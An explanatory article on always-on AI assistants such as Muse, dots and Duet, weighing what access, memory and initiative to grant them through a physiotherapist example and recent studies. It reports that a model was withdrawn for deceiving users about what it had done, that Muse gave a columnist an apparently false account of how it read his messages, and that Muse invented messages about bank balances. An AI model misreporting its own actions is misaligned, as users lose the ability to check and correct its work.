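# Always-on AI assistants: how much access, memory and initiative to give them, and how much control to keep

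## What an always-on assistant is

An always-on assistant is an AI agent that keeps running between conversations, watches the accounts a person has connected to it, and can start work without being asked. It typically reads email and calendars and remembers what it finds there. Depending on its settings, it can also send messages, fill in forms and spend money. The user is the person it works for, who sets its limits. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and its underlying model. Several large providers released such assistants to the public in 2026. The features that make these assistants useful also make their mistakes more serious, because an assistant can leak the whole inbox it has access to, or start the wrong task unasked and finish it before anyone checks.

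*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, distinguishes these systems by persistence rather than by whether they run all the time, so the name is slightly misleading. An ordinary agent receives a task, uses its tools, returns a result and resets, so a designer can judge its safety one task at a time. An always-on agent keeps records that can shape or even authorise what it does weeks later, so checking only the current instruction is no longer enough. The survey's definition is wider than the one used here, since it also covers a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions but works only when someone asks. The assistants discussed below also watch accounts and start tasks without being asked.

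### The working cycle

An always-on assistant needs a trigger to start working, and the simplest is a timer. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reported that Duet, Anthropic's assistant, sends a brief every morning and then looks through the connected accounts every few hours. The checks are spaced out because they use up the subscriber's allowance, and continual checking would use it up much faster. An email that arrives just after a check may therefore sit for hours. Starting the assistant when something happens avoids this delay. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, automations in ChatGPT have since 29 September 2026 been able to start when something changes in a connected app, for instance when new information appears in a channel the user wants followed.

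Once awake, the assistant gathers context. Its language model works only with the material the surrounding software gives it, so this step largely determines how well it can do the rest. The software passes on the new item, searches the connected accounts for anything related, and adds what seems relevant from memory. The search can cover many sources. When the journalist Casey Newton tried one of OpenAI's assistants, which the company calls dots, it found his lease, looked things up on city websites and went through budget files to help him with a form for an insurance broker, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

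Next the model judges whether anything is worth doing, and how much of it to do without the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes this judgement as the heart of the product: Duet has to decide what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first. The model makes that estimate afresh each time, from whatever context it has, and it can err by doing too much or too little. The outcome is one of five responses, in rising order of consequence:

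- It stays silent. For newsletters, receipts and most routine mail this is the right answer.
- It notifies. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger, describes in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) a reminder to answer a message by the deadline stated in it.
- It drafts. Newton's dot wrote an email to a lawyer about a new company vacation policy.
- It asks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.
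- It acts. Newton's dot declined a radio show request that clashed with his schedule.

Finally, the assistant stores what it learned, such as a preference, the result of the task, an unfinished job or a new condition for waking up. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's announcement of its assistant, gives the example of remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The assistant can use stored information in later tasks, but errors can carry over too. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently fill in details of a later action, and that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

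### Chatbots and filters

A chatbot responds when someone asks it a question. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot can help word an email, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it. An always-on assistant removes another step because nobody has to open it first. Siegler considers this the main difference from earlier assistants such as Siri and Alexa. He also thinks it solves a problem with chatbots, which is that people often cannot think what to ask when they can ask for anything.

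An email filter also works unattended, and filters have done so reliably for decades. A filter applies a fixed action when a fixed condition is met, such as moving any message from the internet company to a folder called Bills. Its best property is that anyone can read the rule and predict how it will handle future messages. However, it will file an overcharge like any other bill unless somebody has written a rule about amounts. An always-on assistant can handle cases nobody foresaw, but the user can't predict what it will do by reading a short rule.

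### Access, memory, initiative and control

Four settings describe most of what a user has to decide.

- Access is the accounts, files, devices and sensors the assistant can read from or write to. The exact extent of one grant, such as reading email without sending it, is its permission scope.
- Memory is the information the assistant keeps from one task or conversation to the next.
- Initiative is its freedom to interrupt, prepare or act without a request.
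- Control is the user's practical ability to see, refuse, stop, correct and reverse what it does.

A rise in an internet bill shows what each of them contributes. Dealing with one comes first in OpenAI's list of things a dot does in everyday life, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that one user of Meta's assistant said it had negotiated a lower internet bill. Suppose a household pays $60 a month under a contract that fixes the price until March, and the November bill comes to $78. Few people would notice the extra $18. A well-configured assistant starts work when the bill arrives, compares it with earlier ones, finds the contract, drafts a refund claim, asks whether to send it, and checks the December bill for the credit.

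Without access, the assistant can't start the task, because it sees neither the bill nor the contract. With partial access, the failure is harder to notice. Many companies send an email announcing only that a bill is ready and show the amount on their website. An assistant that can read the inbox but can't log in to the website would see twelve identical notices a year and find nothing wrong.

An assistant needs memory to keep track of anything that leaves no trace in the user's accounts. Without memory, it could still search the inbox for October's bill and spot the difference. But if the user had mentioned in September that she had ordered a faster connection by phone, the assistant would not know that the higher price was correct, and might file a needless claim. It may also file a second claim if it kept no record of the one it filed last week.

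Without initiative, the assistant has everything it needs but does nothing until asked, and the user doesn't ask because they haven't noticed the $18. Shao describes the same kind of initiative in business, where the assistant looks for unpaid invoices and drafts reminders unprompted.

Control limits the damage if the attempt to win the refund goes wrong, but it does not help the attempt succeed. If the supplier refuses, the assistant might reasonably decide that the household should switch suppliers, then cancel the contract and trigger a termination fee larger than the refund. A user with control can see the plan, refuse the cancellation, correct the assumption behind it, and undo steps already taken where possible. All of this depends on the user seeing what the assistant is doing. For that, the assistant must report its work truthfully, and users cannot assume that it will. *OpenAI Unveils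 Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that the day before launching dots, OpenAI announced it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

The settings also interact. In *Meta’s new AI can read your emails, spend your money*, Lacsina says the combination of memory, access and autonomy both makes Meta's assistant useful and raises the question of trust. Wide access is fairly harmless in an assistant that only answers its owner's questions, but much less so in one that writes to strangers on its own initiative. A user who wants more of one setting can often compensate by lowering another. Control is harder to trade because exercising it takes attention. For a user who must approve every step of an $18 refund, it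 would be easier to request the refund by phone.

### The products of 2026

People wanted to build assistants like this long before today's technology existed. Eric Horvitz's LookOut, at Microsoft, offered to schedule meetings it detected in email. Some years later, in the 2000s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded CALO, a project at the institute SRI International that tried to build an office assistant that would learn from its user.

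OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers. The developer Peter Steinberger published it as Clawdbot in November 2025, and it took its present name in January 2026. It appealed mainly to people comfortable running software themselves. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) describes Meta's product as a more consumer-friendly version of OpenClaw.

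Gemini Spark is Google's assistant. Google starts with an advantage in access because it probably already has its likely users' email and calendars, so Siegler found it strange that the company had not moved first.

Muse, from Meta, runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and takes instructions through an app or WhatsApp. It came out on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) bears that date, and ABC News carried an Associated Press report of the launch the same day. Some accounts give 22 September, probably because of Meta's annual conference, where on 23 September Mark Zuckerberg presented additions such as Muse Charm, a small device for talking to the assistant. ABC News noted in its coverage that Muse had already come out earlier that month.

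Muse opened only to adults in the United States. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day, according to Zuckerberg's figures as reported by Shao. It had still not reached European consumers on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Most use is free, with paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month. Some tasks may not work even where Muse is available, since Amazon, for example, has blocked it from its website.

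OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that OpenAI's plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on the expensive Pro and Business Premium plans, and to Enterprise customers as a beta that was off by default. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, lifted the European exclusion and switched dots on by default for Enterprise customers. That makes dots the most widely available of the autumn's three big launches.

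Claude Duet, from Anthropic, is the most restricted of them. It opened on 21 October as a research preview, with a waiting list for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. As of 3 December it was not available to consumers in Europe. Anthropic aims it at professionals and small-business owners. Like Muse and dots, it asks before taking at least some consequential actions.

### A physiotherapist's practice

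The right settings depend heavily on the user, so it helps to have a specific one in mind, here an invented physiotherapist who runs a practice with one colleague. About 100 emails arrive each working day. Patients ask to move appointments and often explain why, sometimes in medical detail. Suppliers send invoices for tape, couches and cleaning. She shares a booking calendar with her colleague and answers the emails on her phone, where her family also messages her about school pick-ups and her father's hospital visits.

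She would like cancelled slots to be filled again, to forget about invoices until they need paying, and to have her evenings free again. An assistant could plausibly help with all of that. It would also handle information about many third parties, meaning anyone, other than the user, whose information it handles or whom it contacts. These include her patients, her colleague and her family, none of whom chose the assistant.

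The volume of her mail matters as much as its content. If the assistant alerted her to one in five of her 100 daily emails, it would interrupt her twenty times a day, mostly while she is treating patients. If it handled 98 of the 100 correctly, it would still make two mistakes a day, or ten in a five-day week. A misfiled newsletter would do no harm, but a wrongly cancelled appointment would lose her an hour's income and perhaps a patient, and a reply that mentioned one patient's diagnosis to another would be a breach of confidence that cannot be undone. She has installed the assistant but has not yet connected any accounts.

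## Choosing the data it may read

The physiotherapist has to connect at least one account before her assistant can do anything, and email is the usual first choice. She can tell little from the connect button about how much access she is granting. That depends on the technical route the assistant uses, and the four common routes differ a great deal.

### How an assistant gets in

Most connections to email and calendars go through a permission page. When a user connects an account, the assistant sends her to Google or Microsoft, which shows her the permissions it is requesting. If she agrees, the company issues the assistant a token, a secret string that grants only those permissions. The assistant never receives her password, and she can cancel the token later in her account settings. Permissions can be fairly narrow. Google has separate ones for reading mail, for sending it, and for seeing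 only details such as the sender, subject and date. Some assistants offer further choices. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse users decide whether the assistant can only read their email or also send it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can also limit a permission to one task or service.

Read-only access to email prevents an assistant from sending or deleting messages, but it usually lets the assistant read the whole mailbox, including attachments and mail from ten years ago. The user probably expects it to read only new messages as they arrive. It can also read password-reset emails, so anyone who gained control of the assistant could ask another website to reset the user's password and then collect the link.

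Some people make the opposite mistake and believe an assistant is reading data they never agreed to share. PolitiFact checked an Instagram post from November 2025, with more than 146,000 likes, claiming that Google had just let its AI read every email in people's Gmail. The feature behind the rumour worked only for users who had given permission. Still, a single feature can use several kinds of data. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) describes Personal Intelligence, which lets Google's Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and the user's searches. Someone who only wanted help with her email might not expect it to use her search history too.

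Many websites offer no such connection, so the assistant opens a browser and logs in as the user. Muse does this from the cloud computer that Meta gives each user, which also stores the user's credentials. The assistant looks like the user to the website, so it can open any page the user could. An assistant that logs in to check one invoice may also see saved cards, an address and every past order. The website sets no scopes, so any limit has to come from the assistant provider's software. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

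The assistant's login to a site usually persists, so it can come back later, although a user is likely to think that it visits the page it needs and leaves. Axios reported at the launch that Meta's virtual computer is private to each person but runs on Meta's infrastructure, so "private" does not mean, as a user may think, that nobody at Meta can look inside. Axios also reported that Meta hoped to release a confidential version, which the company could not see into, before the end of 2026. Meta can use what people ask its models by default, though users can turn that off.

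Phones and computers also have their own permissions, some of them very broad. On Android, an app with notification access can read what other apps show in their notifications, including message previews from encrypted messengers. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but the preview appears after the phone has decrypted it. Someone who has connected only her calendar would probably not expect the assistant to see her Signal messages. She can keep their text out of notifications with a setting in Signal (Tsai, 2026).

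The broadest permission on a Mac is Full Disk Access, which lets an app read nearly everything on the computer. The developer Michael Tsai explains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that his spam filter only needs to read mail, but macOS can't grant that alone, so he has to ask for Full Disk Access, which also covers messages and browsing history. Afterwards the user has no record of what the app opened. On an iPhone, by contrast, someone can agree to everything Muse asks for and it still can't read their email or encrypted messages, as Gruber explains in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (2026). He thinks many people expect the same protection on a Mac and click OK to every request. This is a plausible guess, and he asked Apple's shop staff to tell him whether they were seeing it.

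Another risk is that malicious software could take over an assistant and use the permissions its user granted. *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse, since patched, that could have allowed this if the malware was already on the user's Mac.

The last route is continuous capture, in which the assistant takes frequent screenshots or keeps a microphone open to work out what the user is doing. It captures whatever is on her screen, including her bank's website and the apps she decided not to connect. This overrides her other choices about what it may read, and she may not notice because she probably thinks of it as watching her work. An open microphone in the treatment room would also record her patients.

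### The columnist's messages

Meta brought Muse to the Mac in mid-September 2026. Soon afterwards, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was messaging his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column and offered to do the research, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Muse had anticipated his needs impressively, but Aten remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages.

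When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it replied that it had seen only notification previews and had not been reading his texts. Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, reproduces the exchange from The Verge. Muse's answer seems to have been false. When Aten checked the settings, he found access to Messages switched on. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, considers the answer a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up.

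IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports Meta's response. Andy Stone, the company's head of communications, said that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI laboratory, said that the user must first grant Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings, after which Muse restarts. The options for how much of Messages it may see are greyed out until then. Singleton added that even a bug in Muse could not get around the protections in macOS. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

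Two developers tested the part of this that outsiders can check, whether a Mac app can read Messages without the user's permission. Manton Reece added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's protective sandbox, to try to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. When he tried to go through another app that already had permission, macOS showed a warning that Aten would surely have noticed. Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's setup on a clean virtual Mac and found that the app could only open the settings page where the user has to turn the permission on. He concluded that Aten must have granted it at some point.

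On Full Disk Access, the evidence favours Meta. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, notes that Aten's follow-up article seems to suggest, without quite saying, that he turned the permission on and later off. If Muse could still read his messages after that, the fault might lie in macOS. An old copy of the database would not explain it, because the conversation was only moments old. The tests have no bearing on the Messages connector, which is switched on or off inside Meta's app. Aten says he declined it and found it on anyway, and nobody outside Meta can check this.

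Apple announced on 2 October that it would add controls requiring "very explicit user action" to grant Full Disk Access, but gave no details. Tsai doubts that a sterner warning will help much, because people install Muse so that it can find things in their mail or messages. They would still have to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

### What Muse told Meta's own staff

The second case comes from internal posts by Meta employees who were using Muse, reported in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (18 November 2026). One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister, though as far as she knew she had not given it access to any other apps. A colleague who had been similarly surprised replied that his Muse had permission by default to read Android notifications.

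In one of the stranger posts, an employee who used Muse to follow the weather and tides for fishing said that an ordinary update had ended with the balances of a Capital One account ($2,722.58) and a Charles Schwab account ($5,899.57). He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the accounts were somebody else's. Staff also got messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. After a message about collecting a coffee table, an employee raised the possibility that Muse was leaking context from one account into another.

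Meta explained each kind of message differently. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a member of the AI team blamed the odd ones on hallucination. Muse has built-in prompts meant to draw users back between sessions, and the model was apparently inventing things to say in response. The inventions tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and some people got updates on their Bitcoin balances. As for Signal, a spokesperson pointed out that Android users must opt in before any app can read notifications. The spokesperson also said that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. According to *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026), Meta called the reports isolated incidents.

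The Signal reminder is the more instructive of the two for anyone setting up an assistant. Notification access fully explains it, without a leak or broken encryption. The colleague's "by default" and the spokesperson's "opt in" may both be true, if employees had a different version or if Muse's own switch is already on when the user grants Android's permission. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages about balances "were confirmed as hallucinations", but doesn't say who confirmed it. Hallucination fits the pattern better than a leak, because there is no reason a leak between accounts would expose mainly uncomfortable topics. The employee couldn't tell which it was from his own phone, because an invented balance looks the same as a stranger's real one.

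When an assistant brings up something from an app the user hasn't connected, she should check the device's settings. Asking the assistant is quicker, but Aten tried that and got a confident answer that was probably invented. The relevant settings are the list of apps with notification access on Android, and the lists for Full Disk Access and screen recording on a Mac.

### How much data anticipation needs

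Aten's case suggests that private messages can make an assistant much better at guessing what its user needs. Measuring how much a data source adds requires removing it and comparing the results. Shao, Bian and colleagues did this in November with Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides when to offer help (*Deep Personalization*, 2026).

Coco's observing model takes in recent screenshots and its notes on earlier activity. It records what the user is doing and probably wants, then decides whether to step in. It also learns from users' reactions, such as whether they accept or dismiss its suggestions. The main test used 108 recorded computer sessions and four invented users, ranging from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. A language model played each user and labelled the moments when help would be welcome, and people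 reviewed the positive labels. This gave 3,279 decisions to score.

The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of offers that the user wanted with the share of wanted moments that the assistant caught, so an assistant can't do well by interrupting constantly or by keeping quiet. Three models small enough to run on a personal machine scored as follows, with Coco learning by rewriting its own instructions:

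| Model | No learning | No learning, but told the user's true preferences | Coco without its earlier notes | Full Coco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Without the accumulated notes, the first model's score fell by about a tenth of a point and the other two fell very little. Coco could still see the current screen and had still learned from feedback, which preserved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the improvement. But when the researchers instead trained the model's weights on the feedback, removing the notes lowered the first model's score from 0.46 to 0.29, while the other two again barely changed. How much the notes help seems to depend on the model and on how it learns.

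The column for stated preferences may be the most useful one for an ordinary user. Telling the model what kind of help the person likes doubled the first model's score and more than doubled the third's, and a paragraph of preferences reveals almost no private information. A real user would get somewhat worse results, because the test used the same descriptions that had been used to produce the labels. When the model had to infer a profile from past sessions, scores were only 0.21 to 0.24.

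Past a certain length, extra history can even make answers worse. The same paper tested how well larger models answer questions about long conversations. Given the whole history, GPT-5.5 got 58% right on a test with histories of about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) and 51% on one with about a million. Given a selection of notes from Coco's memory instead, it got 75% and 68%. On a test with conversations short enough for the model to take in easily, it did better with the full history, scoring 94% against 82% with the notes. These questions test recall rather than anticipation, and the models behind this autumn's assistants are newer, but the result is evidence against assuming that connecting ten years of email can only help.

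Ten people also used Coco for a week on their own computers. Its average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52, and the six people who got no useful suggestions on the first day all got some they liked later. Nobody used a version without the notes, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from watching users and how much from their feedback. Opportunities to help counted as missed only when the user asked for help, so the scores are probably too high.

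Coco worked only from the screen, so the physiotherapist can't use the experiments to judge whether access to her calendar would be more useful to her than access to her bank account. She needs a rougher method of her own.

### Twenty missed tasks

For a month, she could list everything she forgot or noticed too late and note where the information for each item had been. She could then count how many of, say, 20 entries an assistant could have caught with access to one source, then two, and so on.

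| Source added | Further tasks caught | Running total | What the source exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 14 | 14 | Patients' reasons for cancelling, invoices, years of old mail |
| Messages | 3 | 17 | Family conversations, her father's health |
| Bank data | 2 | 19 | Every transaction, including who paid for treatment |
| Screen capture | 1 | 20 | All of the above, plus patient records and anything else on screen |

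Email and calendar are clearly worth including, because they cover 70% of the list, mostly unpaid invoices and cancelled slots that she could have offered to somebody else. But access to them is far from harmless, since it would include about 2,000 emails a month, some with medical details. If the rules on patient data where she works don't allow an outside company to handle the emails with medical details, she has to keep those from the assistant, however useful they would be.

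The three tasks in her messages were school pick-ups and a hospital visit. On an iPhone she couldn't give a third-party assistant access to her messages. On a Mac she would have to grant Full Disk Access, and on Android notification access. Either would let the assistant see much more than her family's messages, for the sake of three reminders. Asking the family to put pick-ups in a shared calendar would probably catch most of them, and the assistant already reads the calendar.

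With access to her bank data, the assistant would have caught a failed payment and a supplier who charged her twice. Here too she could share less, because most banks will email customers about failed or large payments. These alerts may miss the double charge, but they reveal only a few payments a month instead of all of them. Some banks would make the decision for her. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has said his bank won't let agents into customers' accounts to act for them, Ma reports.

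Screen capture would have caught one task, a form she left half finished on an insurer's website. It would also have recorded every patient file she opened during the month. She should refuse screen capture and accept the occasional unfinished form.

The counts are right only if the assistant notices everything it can see. If it noticed four in five tasks, email and calendar would catch about 11, and the screen would add less than one on average. The counts also depend on the order in which the sources are added. Screen capture seems to add almost nothing because it comes last, but if she had installed it first, it would have caught some of the tasks now credited to email. She can still safely use the table to see how little a source adds once the others are in place, which is what she needs to know for her decision.

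### Ways to limit what it sees

A read-only scope is the easiest limit to set. It stops the assistant from sending a patient the wrong reply or deleting an invoice, but she has to send every message herself. The assistant can still leak what it reads if it has another way to pass information on, such as a browser. Scopes that limit what the assistant can read protect privacy better, where the service offers them. An assistant that only has to avoid double bookings can work from the times when she is busy, without seeing the patients' names.

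Access for a single task suits things that come up rarely. She could let the assistant into her bank account while it collects figures for her tax return, then log it out. The assistant then can't anticipate problems, because it won't notice a double charge in an account it sees once a year. Granting access each time would also become tiresome for sources it uses every day. One writer Tsai quotes recalls that Apple once made Mac users reconfirm screen-recording permission every week and after every restart, and begs the company not to do the same with Full Disk Access.

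Separate accounts take more work to set up but need little attention afterwards. She could give suppliers a new address, connect only that mailbox, and leave the family's email where it is. Whatever goes wrong with its settings, the assistant can't leak the family's email, because those messages were never in the mailbox it reads. The drawback is that a supplier may keep using the old address, and the assistant will then miss the invoice with no sign that it has.

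A monthly check of permissions takes about ten minutes. It should cover the assistant's list of connected accounts, the websites where its browser is still logged in, and the permissions on the user's phone and computer. These lists can be incomplete. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai describes Mac apps keeping access to folders without the privacy settings showing it. He had assumed such access ended when the app quit. Disconnecting an account stops the assistant from reading it further, but what the assistant has already noted may stay in its memory.

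Another approach lets the assistant see a lot but keeps the data on the user's device. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, partly takes this approach. At Apple's June demonstration, Siri planned a party by searching the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies and drafting an invitation that included the recipe. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that Siri draws on an index of the user's content and on what the screen shows. Requests too complex for the phone go to servers that, according to Apple, keep no user data and can be inspected by outside researchers. The largest model comes from Google's Gemini, and some of the processing was reportedly going to run in Google's data centres. Sullivan writes that users must rely largely on Apple's assurances until outsiders can inspect that arrangement too.

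Processing data on the device limits who else can see it, but doesn't reduce what the assistant can see. Siri may see more than its rivals. Heer notes that in the current version of macOS, users have to exclude the apps they don't want Siri to read, whereas other companies' assistants need permission first. Local processing also needs powerful hardware. In the week-long study, Coco ran its smallest model on an RTX 5090, a top-end graphics card that few home computers have.

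Data that stays on the device still needs protecting, as Microsoft found with Recall. The company announced the feature in May 2024 for new computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall saved a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users could later search for anything they had seen, and the pictures never left the machine. Within weeks, security researchers showed that it stored the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database that malicious software could copy. Microsoft pulled the feature before its launch and rebuilt it. The new version encrypts the pictures, requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them, and is designed to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released it in April 2025. It is off by default, and users can remove it.

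The redesign does little to protect other people whose words appear on the screen. Recall may save a picture of a message that a friend has set to disappear after a day. Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, and warned that this could interfere with the screen readers that blind people use.

The physiotherapist doesn't need any of this for 14 of her 20 tasks. She checks that the rules on patient data allow the assistant to read the practice's mailbox, then connects it with read-only access. She also connects the booking calendar, turns on her bank's email alerts, asks her family to use the shared calendar, and writes the assistant a paragraph about when she wants help. She doesn't connect her messages, bank account or screen.

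## Choosing what it may remember

The physiotherapist's assistant can now read the practice's email and booking calendar. Next she has to decide what it may keep from them.

### How a note reaches a later decision

Suppose the cleaning company emails in January to say that the cleaners will come on Thursdays instead of Tuesdays until the end of March because of building works. The assistant tells her, then writes a note so it doesn't have to find the email again.

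Products differ in when the assistant writes the note. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now adds topics while the user is still chatting, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, from The Next Web, describes a drawback of this change, which is that the end of a conversation was also when a user might have decided it wasn't worth keeping.

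Claude's notes are short text files sorted by topic. Other systems use databases or graphs that link people, events and facts. Most also merge and shorten old notes to save space, which can remove details. The cleaning email could easily shrink to "Cleaners come on Thursdays". Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the one date or reference number that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

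The software then has to choose which notes to give the model. The developer Simon Willison compared two designs in 2025. Claude searched past chats with a tool, and the user could see each search. ChatGPT automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Willison preferred the visible searches because he wants to know what goes into the model's context. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool, which Claude uses to check its stored files before starting a task.

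Finally, the selected notes go into the model's input next to the new email or request. The model has to weigh them against each other, and a short, confident note can easily look more reliable than it is, so in April the assistant may remind the physiotherapist to clear the treatment rooms on the wrong day.

### Facts, inferences, records and instructions

A memory can contain very different kinds of entry, and an error in each does different harm.

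| Kind of entry | Example from the practice | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | She said the practice closes at 4 p.m. on Fridays | The assistant suggests appointments that nobody can keep |
| Inferred trait | She doesn't care about invoices under $50, since she dismissed three alerts about them | It stops mentioning small invoices, and she doesn't notice |
| Record of a past action | It reminded her about the October cleaning bill and she paid | If the payment failed, it won't remind her again |
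| Standing instruction | Mention the $40 fee when a patient cancels on the day | Every reply to a late cancellation repeats the mistake |

The inferred trait is probably the hardest to catch, because a patient who finds the door locked on Friday afternoon will complain, but nobody complains about an alert that never came. The inference may also have been wrong from the start, if she dismissed the alerts only because she was treating someone.

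Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on personal memory, recommends strictly separating what users have said from what a model has inferred, and letting users see and correct the inferences. Otherwise an assistant can treat a passing habit as a permanent trait. Each entry should also include its source, its date and a level of confidence.

Instructions need even more care, because storing one doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. It saved the preference several times but still didn't follow it reliably. An assistant can also lose an instruction partway through a long task. Important instructions are better kept in a product's dedicated settings. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026)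 describes one such setting, Custom Rules, for preferences about taking action.

### What memory adds to anticipation

Assistants use memory to decide what to say, and those that start work unasked also need it to decide whether there is anything to say. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second use in October. Most of the team work at Meta, and they had smart glasses in mind.

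Their benchmark pairs short first-person videos with invented records of a year of the wearer's life. In one clip the wearer comes across caffeine pills, and the memory includes an entry that similar pills recently left the wearer wired for hours. The assistant should advise against the pills. It passes only if it speaks exactly once, within the right stretch of the video (with two seconds' grace), and gives sensible advice based on the memory. The full set has 1,804 pairs, 800 of them for evaluation. For another 150 clips, the researchers deleted the relevant memory, so the assistant should stay silent.

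Each invented year runs to about 618,000 tokens, of which the relevant part makes up 0.19%, or roughly one token in 500. Finding that part and choosing the moment turned out to be much harder than writing the reminder:

| What GPT-5.3-Chat received | Clips handled perfectly |
|---|---|
| The relevant memory, at the right moment | 96% |
| The relevant memory, but it had to choose the moment | 38% |
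| Memories found by a search instead of the relevant one | 15% |

No existing method the researchers tried scored above 15%, whether it summarised the memory or searched it. They then built a system that links memories in a graph and uses a gate to discard those that are accurate but don't justify an interruption. This raised the score of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 7% to 37.5%, and further training raised it to 42.4%. GPT-5.3-Chat scored 38% with the same system, the same as when the researchers gave it the relevant memory and left only the timing to it.

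Timing is easier for an email assistant, because a reminder about an invoice is useful for days, while the caffeine warning has to come within seconds. The model is also older than the ones behind this autumn's assistants. But searching a mailbox poses much the same problem, and the gate's success suggests that an assistant can gain a lot by ignoring most of what it remembers.

Memory can also tell an assistant what to prepare before anyone asks. In May, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, described ProAct, an agent that works in the gaps between conversations. After each exchange it updates its memory and predicts what the user may need next. It then gives each predicted need a score:

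S = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × knowledge gap + w₃ × added value + w₄ × timeliness

The four weights add up to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, ProAct looks for the missing information and prepares a short note with its sources. It then shows the note to the user, saves it for a later reply, or stores it silently.

Say the physiotherapist has a meeting with an insurer next week, and the agent predicts that she will need this year's treatment figures. With equal weights and scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 0.75. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent starts collecting the figures. But if the memory already holds last year's figures and the agent mistakes them for current ones, the scores for the knowledge gap and the added value might both drop to 0.1. The total would then be 0.43, and the agent wouldn't search. An outdated entry can therefore prevent the search that would have corrected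 it. ProAct tries to avoid this by turning entries it recognises as stale into new things to look up, but this doesn't help with stale entries it fails to recognise.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios from 40 fields, with a language model simulating the user. ProAct needed an average of 6.91 turns to finish, about 15% fewer than the 8.11 needed by an agent that only responded to requests, and it made 28% fewer unsupported claims. On a separate memory test, accuracy rose from 74% to 84% with 10,000 tokens of history, and from 83% to 86% with 100,000.

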